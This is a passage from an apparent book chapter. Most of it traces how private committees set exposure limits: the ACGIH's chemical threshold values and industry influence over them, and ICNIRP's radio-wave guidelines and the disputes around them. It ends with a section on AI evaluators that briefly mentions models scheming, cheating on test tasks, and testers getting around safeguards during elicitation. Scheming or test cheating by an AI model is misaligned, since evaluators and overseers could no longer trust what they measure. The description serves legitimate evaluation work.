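The limits for chemicals in workplace air began much as the radiation limits did, with a private committee writing them and governments copying them, but by 1990 critics had seriously damaged the committee's reputation. The committee belonged to the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Despite its name, ACGIH was always a voluntary association with no formal ties to the US government, as Castleman and Ziem (1988) pointed out in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*. Its members, however, came from government agencies. Industrial hygienists measure and control health hazards at work, and the 76 who attended the founding meeting in Washington in June 1938 represented 24 states, three cities, a university and three federal bodies. According to ACGIH's own history, it at first limited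 full membership to two representatives from each government agency in the field.

In 1941 the members approved a committee to recommend maximum concentrations of chemicals in workplace air, and in 1946 the association adopted its first list, of 148 substances. Since 1956 it has called these limits threshold limit values (TLVs). A TLV is the concentration that the ACGIH believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. For gases and vapors the usual unit is parts per million (ppm).

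### From evidence to a number

One committee member drafts the case for a value from animal experiments, studies of volunteers and reports from factories. Since 1962 the committee has published its reasons in a volume called the *Documentation*. In 1964 it began giving notice of changes it was considering, so that outsiders could send data before it decided.

The committee's members had little time to check one another's work. They were unpaid, and in the 1980s the committee's budget was $30,000 a year, mostly for travel. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, estimated that a typical meeting could cover 20 to 30 substances. Each limit therefore depended heavily on whoever drafted it.

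Toluene, a common solvent, shows how the committee reached a number. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, quote its reasoning from the 1976 *Documentation*. People who breathed toluene at 200 ppm had slightly worse coordination, slower reactions, a slower pulse and lower blood pressure. The committee therefore recommended half that concentration:

200 ppm ÷ 2 = 100 ppm

The observation did not require dividing by two rather than by five or ten. The *Documentation* also cited a 1942 experiment in which three volunteers breathed toluene at 100 ppm for eight hours. All three became tired and sleepy, and one had a slight headache. At 50 ppm, one of two volunteers was drowsy and had a very mild headache.

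Tests on five volunteers cannot establish what nearly all workers can tolerate. Even with more volunteers, the committee would have had to decide whether drowsiness counts as harm, and the answer might differ for a clerk and a crane operator. The ACGIH later cut the limit to 20 ppm.

### How the 1968 list became law

Until 1971 the US government did not regulate chemical hazards across industry as a whole, and state agencies had few staff and little power. In 1970 Congress passed a law that created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). For its first two years, OSHA could adopt existing federal standards and industry consensus standards without holding hearings or inviting comments.

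The ACGIH's 1968 list already counted as a federal standard, because the government had applied it to its own contractors. In 1971 OSHA issued about 425 limits, most of them from that list. OSHRC, the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations, later said in *Senco Products, Inc.* that an August 1971 revision printed the values in OSHA's own tables and did not refer to any ACGIH publication. A factory manager reading the rule would not have seen that any of the limits came from the ACGIH.

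OSHA had little choice if it wanted to cover hundreds of substances quickly. By 1988 it had completed only 24 standards for individual substances under its normal procedure. At that rate, 425 would have taken it about 300 years:

24 standards ÷ 17 years ≈ 1.4 a year

425 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 300 years

West Germany had already adopted the ACGIH's values in 1955, and they strongly influenced limits in Britain, Japan, Sweden and at least ten other countries. Developing countries relied on them too. In the 1980s, after Germany had followed the list for about three decades, its authorities reviewed the evidence more thoroughly than anyone there had before, first for 150 substances and then for 300 more. They concluded that fewer than 10% of the limits had enough support from animal tests and experience in industry.

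The values also spread beyond the workplace. *The role of threshold limit values in U.S. air pollution policy* (Robinson and Paxman, 1992) examines their use in national policy during the 1980s. The ACGIH had written the values for adults on a working day, but children and sick people breathe the air around a factory day and night.

After two years the shortcut expired. To change a limit, OSHA now had to publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asked for one. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit for benzene and ruled that, before tightening a limit, OSHA also had to show that workers faced a significant risk at existing exposures. Meanwhile the ACGIH could revise its list every year. OSHA's limits were in regulations, as the American radiation committee had advised in 1955, but its procedures made them nearly as hard to change as a statute.

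### Companies and their own products

Castleman and Ziem, two independent health consultants, traced where the values came from. They read the 1986 *Documentation* for all of the nearly 600 chemicals on the list and noted where the committee had relied on unpublished letters, reports or calls from companies. They judged this material important for 89 substances and found that it was the only evidence for another 15, for a total of 104, or more than one in six.

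They then looked for the originals and found written copies of far less than half. They asked 17 companies for their documents, and nine sent something or commented on their work. One DuPont study had exposed six rats to an iron compound. The *Documentation* mentioned that none had died but left out that all six had shrunken testicles. It is unclear whether DuPont ever told the committee about this.

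From 1970, company employees also worked on the committee itself. According to its minutes, the committee gave Theodore Torkelson, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, primary responsibility for drafting the values for many of Dow's major products, and gave James Morgan of DuPont the same role for DuPont's. In their 1994 article, Castleman and Ziem counted more than 40 Dow products assigned to Torkelson and 20 DuPont products assigned to Morgan and a colleague.

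In 1961 Torkelson and two colleagues published animal tests in which vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, had effects at 100 ppm. They recommended a limit of 50 ppm; the existing limit was 500. When the committee proposed that lower limit, about 50 company representatives met its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, in Pittsburgh in 1966 and told him it might be too low. The committee put off the change, at Torkelson's own suggestion, to wait for more experience. It lowered the limit only to 200 ppm in 1971, after Dow reported liver problems in workers exposed to about 300 ppm.

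In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer. OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm that year. The industry met it and soon started growing again. The ACGIH did not adopt a new limit until 1977, when it chose 5 ppm.

In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering a lower limit for tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive. On April 1 a DuPont employee reported that workers exposed to more than the existing limit had urinary lead levels not significantly above a high normal. The committee met over the next two days and raised the limit by a third. Castleman and Ziem found no written version of the report, which was apparently made by telephone.

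The committee had difficulty getting data because companies held most of the information about workers' exposure and health and did not have to share it. Stokinger complained in 1969 that the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances was "pathetic". If the committee had refused unpublished data, it would have had to leave many substances off the list or guess. This explains why it asked companies for evidence, but not why it let their employees draft the limits. The companies also had a reason to share data selectively. A 1966 DuPont memo described reporting data to the ACGIH as particularly important where the company thought a limit was too low.

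Unpublished evidence may be correct, and Castleman and Ziem acknowledged that other reviewers would have produced a slightly different list of 104. Their argument is stronger for substances that OSHA had studied separately. The table uses Castleman and Ziem's figures to compare the ACGIH's 1987 values with the limits OSHA had set through its full procedure.

| Substance | ACGIH value | OSHA limit | Ratio |
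|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride | 5 ppm | 1 ppm | 5 |
| Benzene | 10 ppm | 1 ppm | 10 |
| Lead | 0.15 mg per cubic meter | 0.05 mg per cubic meter | 3 |
| Chrysotile asbestos | 2 fibers per cubic centimeter | 0.2 fibers per cubic centimeter | 10 |

These substances were among the most dangerous and most closely studied, so the gap may have been smaller for others. But where OSHA had managed to do its own analysis, the private committee's list lagged behind the law.

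### Limits that matched the factories

Roach and Rappaport tested the values against the committee's own evidence. They collected about 80% of the published studies cited in the 1976 *Documentation*, in which 225 of 488 values relied at least partly on human experience. They kept the studies that measured both how much people had breathed and how many had suffered the effect the limit was meant to prevent. This left 158 groups of people exposed to 70 substances.

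Of the workers exposed at or below the limits, 17% were affected, though hardly anyone should have been if the limits protected nearly all workers. The share affected ranged from nobody in 11 groups to everybody in eight. Roach and Rappaport repeated the exercise for the 1986 edition with 72 groups exposed at or below the limits, and found that the share affected was 14%.

These percentages are rough. Half the groups had about ten people or fewer, and many of the effects were mild, such as a sore throat. One group of 1,182 workers who handled the explosive tetryl made up nearly half of the people in the 1976 total, and only 4% of that group were affected. Without it, the overall figure would rise from 17% to about 27%. On the other hand, doctors may be more likely to study and publish on workplaces where people are ill, which would make the limits look worse than they were.

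Roach and Rappaport also found that, in the 1976 data, the share of people affected did not correlate with how far their exposure was above or below the limit. The limits did correlate with the exposures that the studies had found in workplaces and experiments. Differences in those exposures accounted statistically for 26% of the variation in the limits in 1976 and 61% in 1986. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure reported. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had tended to choose levels it thought industry could already achieve.

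The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Employers handle very poisonous substances more carefully, so both exposures and limits will be low for them even if a committee considers only health. For 1986 the researchers had also selected only studies at or below the limits, which would bring the figures closer together. Their comparison of texts is more persuasive. For 21 of 28 substances, the studies cited in 1976 had reported harmful effects in people exposed below the limit the committee then recommended.

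The history of the list also supports their conclusion. The committee acknowledged in the 1940s that it was balancing health against cost to industry. It raised the limit for lead in 1957, and later editions of the *Documentation* record that employers had found the old limit hard to meet. In 1968 Stokinger praised limits based on industrial experience because they were realistic and avoided "wasteful over-engineering" of factories.

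The radiation committees also weighed cost, and doing so was not improper in itself. But the ACGIH had come to describe its limits as protecting health, so employers and workers could not tell how much protection it had given up to save money.

### The association's answer

Stokinger replied in 1988 that in more than 40 years no serious harm had occurred where employers kept exposures at or below the values. Roach and Rappaport asked why, then, the committee had lowered its values for benzene and vinyl chloride so far. Ernest Mastromatteo, then the committee's chair, maintained that the values rested on health evidence and that each had a published justification, but he conceded that they might not protect unusually susceptible workers. The ACGIH also pointed out that company representatives were consultants without an official vote, but this was a weak defense because they had drafted many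 of the values on which the others voted.

Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the committee. When Hervey Elkins, a longtime member from the Massachusetts state government, retired in 1975, he complained that industry representatives often recommended limits well above those used in their own plants. Hector Blejer, a federal expert, resigned in 1980 to protest what he saw as growing industry bias.

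The association revised its *Documentation* in the early 1990s and removed the references to unpublished company material. But according to Castleman and Ziem, it did not review the limits that had depended on that material. For 85% of the substances whose entries it revised in 1991, nobody had re-examined the limit in the previous five years. The new entries cited only published work, so readers could no longer see which limits had been decided by what a company said.

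Its conflict-of-interest policy was also weak. As of 1993, a member who suspected a conflict was supposed to discuss it with the chairman. Members did not have to disclose their consulting income, even to the ACGIH, and no rule barred them from working on a client's product. US government advisory committees already required public disclosure. The ACGIH could easily have adopted the same rule, and its refusal probably damaged trust more than the original conflicts, which had arisen when companies were almost the only source of data.

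### The court strikes down the update

While this dispute continued, OSHA tried to update its limits all at once. In January 1989 it issued a rule for 428 substances. The rule lowered 212 limits and set 164 new ones, and about 90% of the final limits were identical to the ACGIH's. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

Industry groups sued because they thought the agency had not justified the limits, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued because it thought many were too lax. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. In its opinion, *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations* (Justia), the court accepted that OSHA could rely on the ACGIH as it might on any expert consultant. But it held that the law required the agency itself to establish that each substance posed a significant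 risk at existing exposures and that each affected industry could meet the new limit.

OSHA had skipped much of this work. Its limit for bismuth telluride seemed to rest on a single study in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the limit. It cited no studies for vegetable oil mist. It had judged whether dry cleaners could afford a stricter limit on their main solvent by comparing the cost with the earnings of the entire personal-services sector, including funeral homes and barbers.

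Some of the new limits were also too weak by OSHA's own measure. The agency normally treated a risk of one in 1,000 as significant, but it estimated that the vinyl bromide limit would still allow 40 extra deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed over their careers.

The judges accepted that a mass update might be the only practical way to modernize the limits, but told OSHA to ask Congress for the authority. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but the outcome was extreme. She thought the court should have left in place the limits that nobody had challenged. The court delayed enforcing its decision while the government considered an appeal (OSHA, 1993), but the old limits then returned.

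The law let OSHA accept the ACGIH's judgment without redoing the analysis, but only for two years. The old values therefore stayed in force even though OSHA had never analyzed most of them, and stricter values were struck down because OSHA's analysis of them was insufficient. In Haas's terms, the numbers became routine but deference to the experts did not, because the government could not easily adopt their revisions.

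### Sued by industry, cited by government

Industry also challenged the ACGIH directly. In 1991 a trade group, the Formaldehyde Institute, used the association's own bylaws to contest a proposed lower limit for formaldehyde. Lawsuits followed, and by 2008 they were serious enough for the association's partner foundation to set up a fund to keep the limits going. ACGIH explains that "recent legal challenges" and the state of the economy had put its work at risk. Even winning such cases can hurt a small association, because it pays its lawyers from the same budget that supports its committees.

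The lawsuits suggest that the limits had become stricter, or at least less acceptable to companies. Membership had meanwhile opened to people outside government. Since 2013, anyone who spends at least half their working time on occupational or environmental health and safety has been able to become a voting member. The members elect the board, which appoints the committees.

The values have kept much of their professional authority. Two decades after the main critiques, *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011) described them as the most widely accepted limits in the United States and most other countries. Professionals needed a current list, and the law did not provide one. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) reported that about 470 of the thousands of substances in commercial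 use had a legal limit. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, had supported updating the legal limits.

As of 2026, OSHA still describes many of its own limits as "outdated and inadequate" and recommends that employers consider stricter ones, including the ACGIH's. It also requires manufacturers to print the ACGIH's values on safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals. The ACGIH says that its values consider only health and that governments should not adopt them as legal standards without studying cost and feasibility, which is close to what the appeals court told OSHA in 1992.

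Voluntary use is harder to establish. ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* reports a trade magazine's survey of its subscribers, in which 85% of safety staff used OSHA's limits and 35% used the ACGIH's. About a quarter used their own company's limits, which were almost always stricter than OSHA's. Subscribers to a safety magazine are probably more careful than most, so the true share who follow the ACGIH may be lower.

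Companies can also use TLVs to defend themselves in injury suits, by arguing that they believed exposures were below the TLV and that the TLV was safe. Lawyers call this the TLV defense. A strict value makes the argument harder, but an old or lenient one can protect a company that has harmed its workers.

The legal limit can be much higher than the private one. For toluene, the legal limit is still 200 ppm, while the ACGIH's is 20 ppm, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't Protect Workers*. A factory with 150 ppm of toluene in the air is therefore within the law, although the solvent's data sheet must show the ACGIH limit, which the factory exceeds more than sevenfold.

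## Limits for radio waves: a body built on the radiation model

Physicists class radio waves and microwaves as non-ionizing radiation because, unlike X-rays, they carry too little energy to knock electrons out of atoms. By 1970 radar, broadcasting and microwave ovens were exposing more people to them, and the ICRP was an obvious candidate to set limits. Its members discussed the idea in London in April 1971. According to the ICRP's published summary, which includes no reasons, they made "no concrete decision", so the commission stayed out by default.

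ICRP probably declined to cover non-ionizing radiation partly because its members were experts on ionizing radiation, whereas microwaves need different instruments and injure the body differently. The commission was also short of money, and at the same meeting it discussed asking for direct grants and negotiating royalties with its publisher. In 1976 the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), which represents the profession worldwide, asked ICRP to reconsider, but it reaffirmed its position. In its *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977), ICRP agreed that some sources of non-ionizing radiation needed control but held that the subject lay outside its field.

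IRPA, the profession's international association, formed a working group in 1974 and made it a permanent committee in 1977. The committee wrote practical guides for the International Labour Organization (ILO) and health criteria documents with the WHO. In 1992 IRPA chartered it as an independent body, the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), whose 1998 guidelines mention the work with the WHO in their opening. According to ICNIRP's *Aim, Status & History*, it is a nonprofit association registered in Munich and formally recognized by the WHO and the ILO. IRPA's *ICNIRP* page adds that IRPA still gives it a little money.

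In Green's terms this was entrepreneurial authority, since no state delegated it. But the new commission began with advantages that the ICRP had taken decades to acquire. The ILO and the WHO already knew the work of the commission's members. *Background of the INIRC* describes the commission as responsible for non-ionizing radiation "in the same way as" the ICRP is for ionizing radiation.

ICNIRP also copied the ICRP's form. Its *Principles for Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2020) is based on the ICRP's principles and describes similar rules for membership. Radiation-protection bodies and sitting members propose candidates, and the main commission elects them for up to three four-year terms. Members may not have commercial interests, and they publish yearly declarations. ICNIRP takes money only from public and non-commercial bodies, which have included the German environment ministry,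 the European Union and the New Zealand health ministry. These rules are much stricter than the ACGIH's were in 1993, although some of the governments that follow ICNIRP's limits also help fund the commission.

### From one degree to 0.08 watts per kilogram

Radio waves heat the body by making its water molecules rotate and its charged particles move. Scientists measure the power absorbed in watts per kilogram of tissue (W/kg). The main limit protects the whole body from overheating. ICNIRP's *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020) sets out how the commission reached that limit.

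A person's core temperature varies by as much as 1°C over a normal day. When it rises further, accidents become more likely, and above 40°C heat stroke can kill. Research on radio waves had not shown exactly where harm begins, so ICNIRP used a rise of 1°C as its threshold. It took this figure from the guidelines on heat at work published by the ACGIH, which is also a private committee.

The next step was to find how much radio power warms a person by 1°C. Computer models and animal experiments suggest about 6 W/kg for at least an hour, for a naked adult resting in a room at 28°C. ICNIRP chose a lower figure, 4 W/kg averaged over 30 minutes, and then divided it by what it calls reduction factors:

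4 W/kg ÷ 10 = 0.4 W/kg for workers

4 W/kg ÷ 50 = 0.08 W/kg for the public

For a 70-kilogram adult, the public limit is 5.6 watts over the whole body. The same person produces about 70 watts of heat at rest and more than 800 when running.

The factor of 10 allows for scientific uncertainty, differences in how well people shed heat, hot weather and physical work. The public gets a further factor of five, for a total of 50, because it includes children and sick people, and because most people do not know when they are exposed and cannot take precautions. Physiology justifies some margin, but not 50 specifically over 30 or 100, and ICNIRP acknowledges that choosing such factors depends largely on expert judgment.

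A different limit usually constrains phones, because they heat a small part of the head. ICNIRP assumes that 20 W/kg in any 10 grams of the head or torso might warm deep tissue by 2°C. It divides this by 2 for workers and by 10 for the public, which gives a public limit of 2 W/kg. For whole-body heating, it divides the threshold by 50 for the public. The margins for local heating are smaller because it depends less on the weather and does less serious harm.

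The figure of 4 W/kg predates the current argument for it. In the 1980s, standard-setters relied on experiments in which animals stopped performing learned tasks when microwaves heated them. Critics of ICNIRP have traced the figure to experiments on eight rats and five monkeys, exposed for an hour or less. The commission now defends it with human physiology and computer models. By 2020 it thought the uncertainty had shrunk enough to justify smaller reduction factors, and so looser limits, but it kept the old factors because it considered stability more important. The ICRP likewise kept its limit for workers in 1977 but gave it a new justification.

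### A threshold instead of an accepted risk

The ICRP limits skin burns in the same way, but under the linear no-threshold model, a worker at its dose limit still runs some risk of cancer and would run half that risk at half the dose. If ICNIRP is right about radio waves, a person at its limit faces no added risk, so halving the exposure achieves nothing. ICNIRP accepts that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable where a hazard has no threshold, but it considers further reduction unnecessary where its limits are well below a threshold.

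A threshold greatly helps a scientific body seeking deference. The ICRP has to ask ministers to accept its view of how many deaths are tolerable, whereas ICNIRP presents its limits as a finding about health and explicitly leaves social and economic questions to governments. Jasanoff would probably call this a well-defended boundary between science and policy.

Some value judgments remain, mostly in deciding what counts as harm. Short, intense pulses of microwaves can make a person hear sounds, because tissue in the head expands very slightly and the inner ear detects it. The 1998 guidelines restricted such pulses, but ICNIRP dropped the restriction in 2020 because it had no evidence that the sounds damage health. It also accepts warming of the testes that might temporarily reduce sperm production, since ordinary sitting does the same. Both decisions are defensible, but someone who hears radar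 pulses might reasonably want protection from them.

A limit based on a threshold is also more vulnerable to new evidence. When the risk estimate for ionizing radiation rose fourfold, the ICRP lowered its limit and kept its system. If radio waves caused cancer without heating tissue, a threshold based on a rise of 1°C would be irrelevant, and nobody would know how much protection a factor of 50 gave. Meanwhile, ICNIRP has little to offer people who worry about such effects. It cannot recommend reducing exposure further without casting doubt on its own threshold, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission could demand cleaner reactors in 1971 while keeping its dose limits, because it already assumed that lower doses were safer.

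### Who follows the limits

ICNIRP published its first full guidelines on radio waves in 1998. In July 1999 the Council of the European Union recommended that member states adopt the same limits for the public. The recommendation was not binding, but a 2013 directive on workers was. More than 50 countries have used ICNIRP's guidelines. Under English planning policy, local councils should not set health safeguards different from ICNIRP's. A council that doubts the limits still has to apply them, because the national government has chosen to defer to ICNIRP.

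The 2020 revision kept the whole-body limits but averaged exposure over 30 minutes instead of 6, which better matches how slowly the body warms. The larger changes concerned frequencies above 6 gigahertz, which some 5G networks use. The old rules averaged power over 20 square centimeters of the body, so a narrow beam that hit only 4 square centimeters could have reached five times the limit there. ICNIRP now averages over 4 square centimeters. Australia adopted the new limits in 2021.

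The United States follows bodies other than ICNIRP. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set its limits in 1996 using recommendations from the IEEE, an engineers' association, and from the NCRP, which had been willing to take up radio waves when the ICRP was not. The FCC's whole-body limits are the same as ICNIRP's, and its limit for phones is somewhat stricter. Both systems start from 4 W/kg and rely on much of the same research, so their agreement adds little independent support for the limits.

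Several countries are stricter. Italy adopted a limit of 6 volts per meter for homes, schools and other places where people spend at least four hours a day. ICNIRP's guideline for a phone mast at 900 megahertz is about 41 volts per meter. Power rises with the square of the field:

(41 ÷ 6)² ≈ 47

Italy allowed about 1/47 as much power as ICNIRP did. Switzerland applies similarly low limits to each installation near homes, and India cut its limits to a tenth of ICNIRP's in 2012. Russia and China also have stricter limits, which came partly from Soviet research that reported effects without heating.

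Italy and Switzerland added a precaution for political reasons, without claiming to have found a lower threshold. ICNIRP says that choice belongs to governments. Commercial needs have pushed limits up. Poland had allowed 0.1 watts per square meter, but in 2020, as companies prepared for 5G, it adopted ICNIRP's guidelines, which allow up to 10. Italy raised its limit to 15 volts per meter in 2024. The stricter limits had made networks harder to build in both countries, which explains the changes better than any new respect for the commission.

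### The case against the commission

ICNIRP's longest-running critic is *Microwave News*, an American newsletter. Its *Briefing in Geneva This Week* (2023) called the commission "a private, self-perpetuating, secretive group". The commission is private and chooses its own members. "Secretive" is less fair, because it publishes its accounts, its members' interests and drafts for public comment, though it does not promise to answer every comment. Self-selection matters more here than it did at the ICRP, because scientists disagree about whether radio waves can do harm without heating, and a commission that elects its own successors can keep one side of that dispute out indefinitely.

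Critics also object that ICNIRP's members review their own work. For its 2020 guidelines, ICNIRP relied mainly on a 2014 WHO draft, a 2015 report by a European Commission committee, and three reports from the Swedish radiation authority. Lennart Hardell, a Swedish cancer researcher who believes phones cause brain tumors, counted four serving ICNIRP members and one former member in the six-person core group for the WHO draft. By citing that draft, ICNIRP was relying partly on its own members' work. The head of the WHO's radiation program, Emilie van Deventer, also commented on drafts of ICNIRP's principles. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people specialize in this subject, but governments should not count agreement between the WHO and ICNIRP as two separate opinions.

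The third complaint is that ICNIRP discounts every effect except heating, though it does set separate limits for nerve stimulation at lower frequencies. The commission replies that it considers all reported effects, including those at low levels and those nobody can explain, but generally wants independent confirmation, good methods and consistency with current scientific understanding before it acts on one. Medical Xpress' *Updated guidelines for exposure to high-frequency electromagnetic fields* (2020) quotes the commission's view that extensive research below the heating threshold has not shown "any conclusive evidence of adverse effects".

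The commission sensibly requires independent confirmation, since a field with thousands of experiments will produce many false alarms. Its requirement that findings fit current understanding is more questionable, because a real effect without a known mechanism would fail that test at first. The commission does not hold its own threshold to the same standard of proof. It adopted 1°C as a cautious assumption, although nobody had shown a specific threshold for harm.

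The dispute intensified over a $30 million experiment by the US National Toxicology Program, which reported in 2018. The program exposed rats to phone signals for about nine hours a day over two years and found "clear evidence" of cancer in males, which developed rare heart tumors. Microwave News' *New Challenge to ICNIRP* reports that ICNIRP called the findings unconvincing and not enough to recommend precaution. The lowest exposure was 1.5 W/kg, about 19 times the public limit, and the highest was above the 4 W/kg that ICNIRP associates with harmful heating. The exposed males also lived longer than the unexposed ones, which is hard to interpret. But the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported the same kind of tumor in male rats at about 0.1 W/kg, close to the public limit.

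In 2022 some of the critics set up a rival commission and, Microwave News reported, demanded an independent evaluation of the limits. Ronald Melnick, who had designed the American rat study, led the writing of its first paper. He knew the subject as well as anyone on ICNIRP, though he was defending his own experiment. The journal offered ICNIRP space to reply in the same issue, but ICNIRP declined. It may have wanted to avoid giving its rivals equal standing, but not replying has a drawback for a body that depends on persuasion.

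### What the WHO's reviewers found

In October 2019, months before ICNIRP published guidelines that relied on the 2014 draft, the WHO reopened its own assessment. It called for new reviews of the research on ten kinds of health effect. Microwave News wrote that some observers took this as a sign that the WHO wanted opinions from outside ICNIRP. Most of the reviews appeared in 2024 and 2025.

Ken Karipidis of Australia's radiation agency led the main review of cancer in people, which covered 63 studies. It found, with moderate certainty, that using a mobile phone does not raise the risk of brain cancer, even after ten years or more. This fits data from national cancer registries, which show that brain cancer rates have stayed roughly level while phone use has risen sharply. Karipidis is a member of ICNIRP, and at least one of his coauthors, Martin Röösli, was also a member.

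Meike Mevissen of the University of Bern led the review of 52 studies of cancer in laboratory animals. Her team had high certainty that, in rats, radio waves increased the heart tumors found in the American study and gliomas, a type of brain tumor. One member, Andrew Wood, had served in ICNIRP's group of outside experts, so a tie to the commission did not guarantee a reassuring result. The other reviews mostly found little effect on thinking or symptoms, or evidence too weak to support a conclusion, but a review of animal experiments on male fertility found fewer pregnancies after males had been exposed.

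Together the two cancer reviews make a large risk from phones unlikely, because such a risk should have appeared in people by now, but they do not rule out a small one. They also weaken ICNIRP's position on the animal evidence, since reviewers commissioned by its closest partner gave high ratings to findings that ICNIRP had called unconvincing. Melnick and his colleagues argued in 2025 that the reviews of human studies were too flawed to provide any assurance of safety. If later experiments confirm the tumors at levels that do not heat tissue, ICNIRP will have to decide how much risk is acceptable, as the ICRP does.

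### In court

Judges have mostly considered whether an official was entitled to rely on the limits, without assessing the science behind them. In 2004 the English Court of Appeal ruled against a planning inspector who had refused phone masts near schools in Harrogate because of parents' fears. The company had shown that the masts met ICNIRP's guidelines, and under government policy that was normally enough.

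A US federal appeals court was more demanding in 2021. In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC*, it held that the FCC had not properly explained its decision to keep its 1996 limits. The agency had relied on brief assurances from the Food and Drug Administration and had not dealt with evidence about children, long-term exposure and illnesses other than cancer. The court accepted the agency's explanation on cancer and took no position on whether the limits were safe. As with OSHA's chemical limits in 1992, the agency could use outside expertise but had to show its own reasoning.

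Only an Italian case went against ICNIRP itself. In January 2020 an appeals court in Turin upheld compensation for Roberto Romeo, a telephone company employee who had developed a benign tumor of the hearing nerve after years of heavy phone use at work. The judges gave less weight to some research that found no cancer risk, citing its authors' conflicts of interest, which they took to include membership of ICNIRP. The ruling did not change Italy's limits, but it shows how self-selection and shared authorship can damage a body's standing even when nobody has proved its science wrong.

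### Ministries and neighbors

Regulators had good reasons to accept ICNIRP's limits. They needed numbers that engineers could measure, and the WHO recommended these. Accepting them did not require regulators to defend any deaths. The limits were also easy to obey, because people near phone masts typically receive a small fraction of what the guidelines allow. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence of deference, if the test is whether people follow a limit when it is burdensome. Governments also had a financial interest. Britain raised £22.5 billion in 2000 by selling licenses for mobile networks, and those licenses would have been worth less under a limit that made the networks hard to build.

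People living beside a new mast saw the same limit differently. They had not chosen the exposure, and the company that put up the mast would profit. They wanted to know whether scientists might have missed something, and a calculation based on heating could not settle that. ICNIRP told them that further precaution had no proven benefit, while the Italian and Swiss governments were taking precautions. No evidence would have persuaded some opponents, such as the arsonists who attacked dozens of masts in Britain in 2020 after false rumors that 5G was spreading COVID-19.

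Experiments that Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz published in 2005 suggest that stricter limits would not have won these people over. Participants who read that the authorities were taking precautions against mobile phone radiation became more worried, apparently because they saw the precautions as a sign of danger. Italy's limit was among the strictest in Europe when 5G arrived, yet hundreds of its municipalities still tried to stop the new network.

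## What AI evaluators measure, and who sets the limits

The organizations that test advanced AI models, like the physicists who could measure X-rays in the 1920s, have a skill that others need and mostly lack. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how well models do long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Transluce, a research laboratory in San Francisco, builds tools for examining models' behavior. Other groups specialize in testing models for hacking ability.

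Governments also run tests. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the institute the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It tests leading models, often before release, but does not approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which printed the American radiation handbooks when it was still the National Bureau of Standards. Neither government set up its institute with the power to impose safety limits.

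### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation of a dangerous capability starts with a way a model could contribute to harm. For example, a model could help an inexperienced criminal break into a hospital's computers. Evaluators work out what the criminal would have to do, which steps are hard today, and what skills those steps require. They cannot attack a real hospital, so they design safe tasks that need the same skills. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year, describes "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must find an item hidden in a target computer. Software can score these tasks by checking whether the model found the item.

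A safe test task is useful only if it resembles the dangerous task it stands in for. AISI found that the same model could do well at one kind of hacking and badly at another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. If evaluators are worried about novice attackers, they should give the model instructions that a novice might write.

Evaluators then need a baseline, usually how well people do on the same tasks. The result depends on which people they choose, how much time they allow and whether they permit internet searches. In 2025 SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical laboratory virology. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the full test. The model was clearly better at answering such questions, but that does not show that a novice could do the laboratory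 work with its help.

The next step, elicitation, is to get the model's best performance. Evaluators rewrite the instructions, give the model software tools, train it further on similar problems, or find ways around its safeguards. They tune this setup on one group of tasks and measure the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would overstate its ability. Results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) the model may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which AISI let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. Self-interest does not easily explain OpenAI's advice to use the strongest setup, because its own models are among those tested and the advice tends to make them look more dangerous.

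Evaluators run the tasks several times and check the records for cheating, broken tasks and refusals. AISI planned three levels of effort, starting with automated tests that take a few days. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of work by specialists. If that also raises concern, experts may spend several weeks probing the model or comparing how people perform with and without it.

Evaluators can usually conclude more from a model's success at a task than from its failure. Success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, while failure shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed with the budget they had. In 2024 AISI considered the science too young for evaluators to certify any system as safe.

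### A unit made of human hours

The closest thing AI evaluators have to a common unit is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't show how long a model works.

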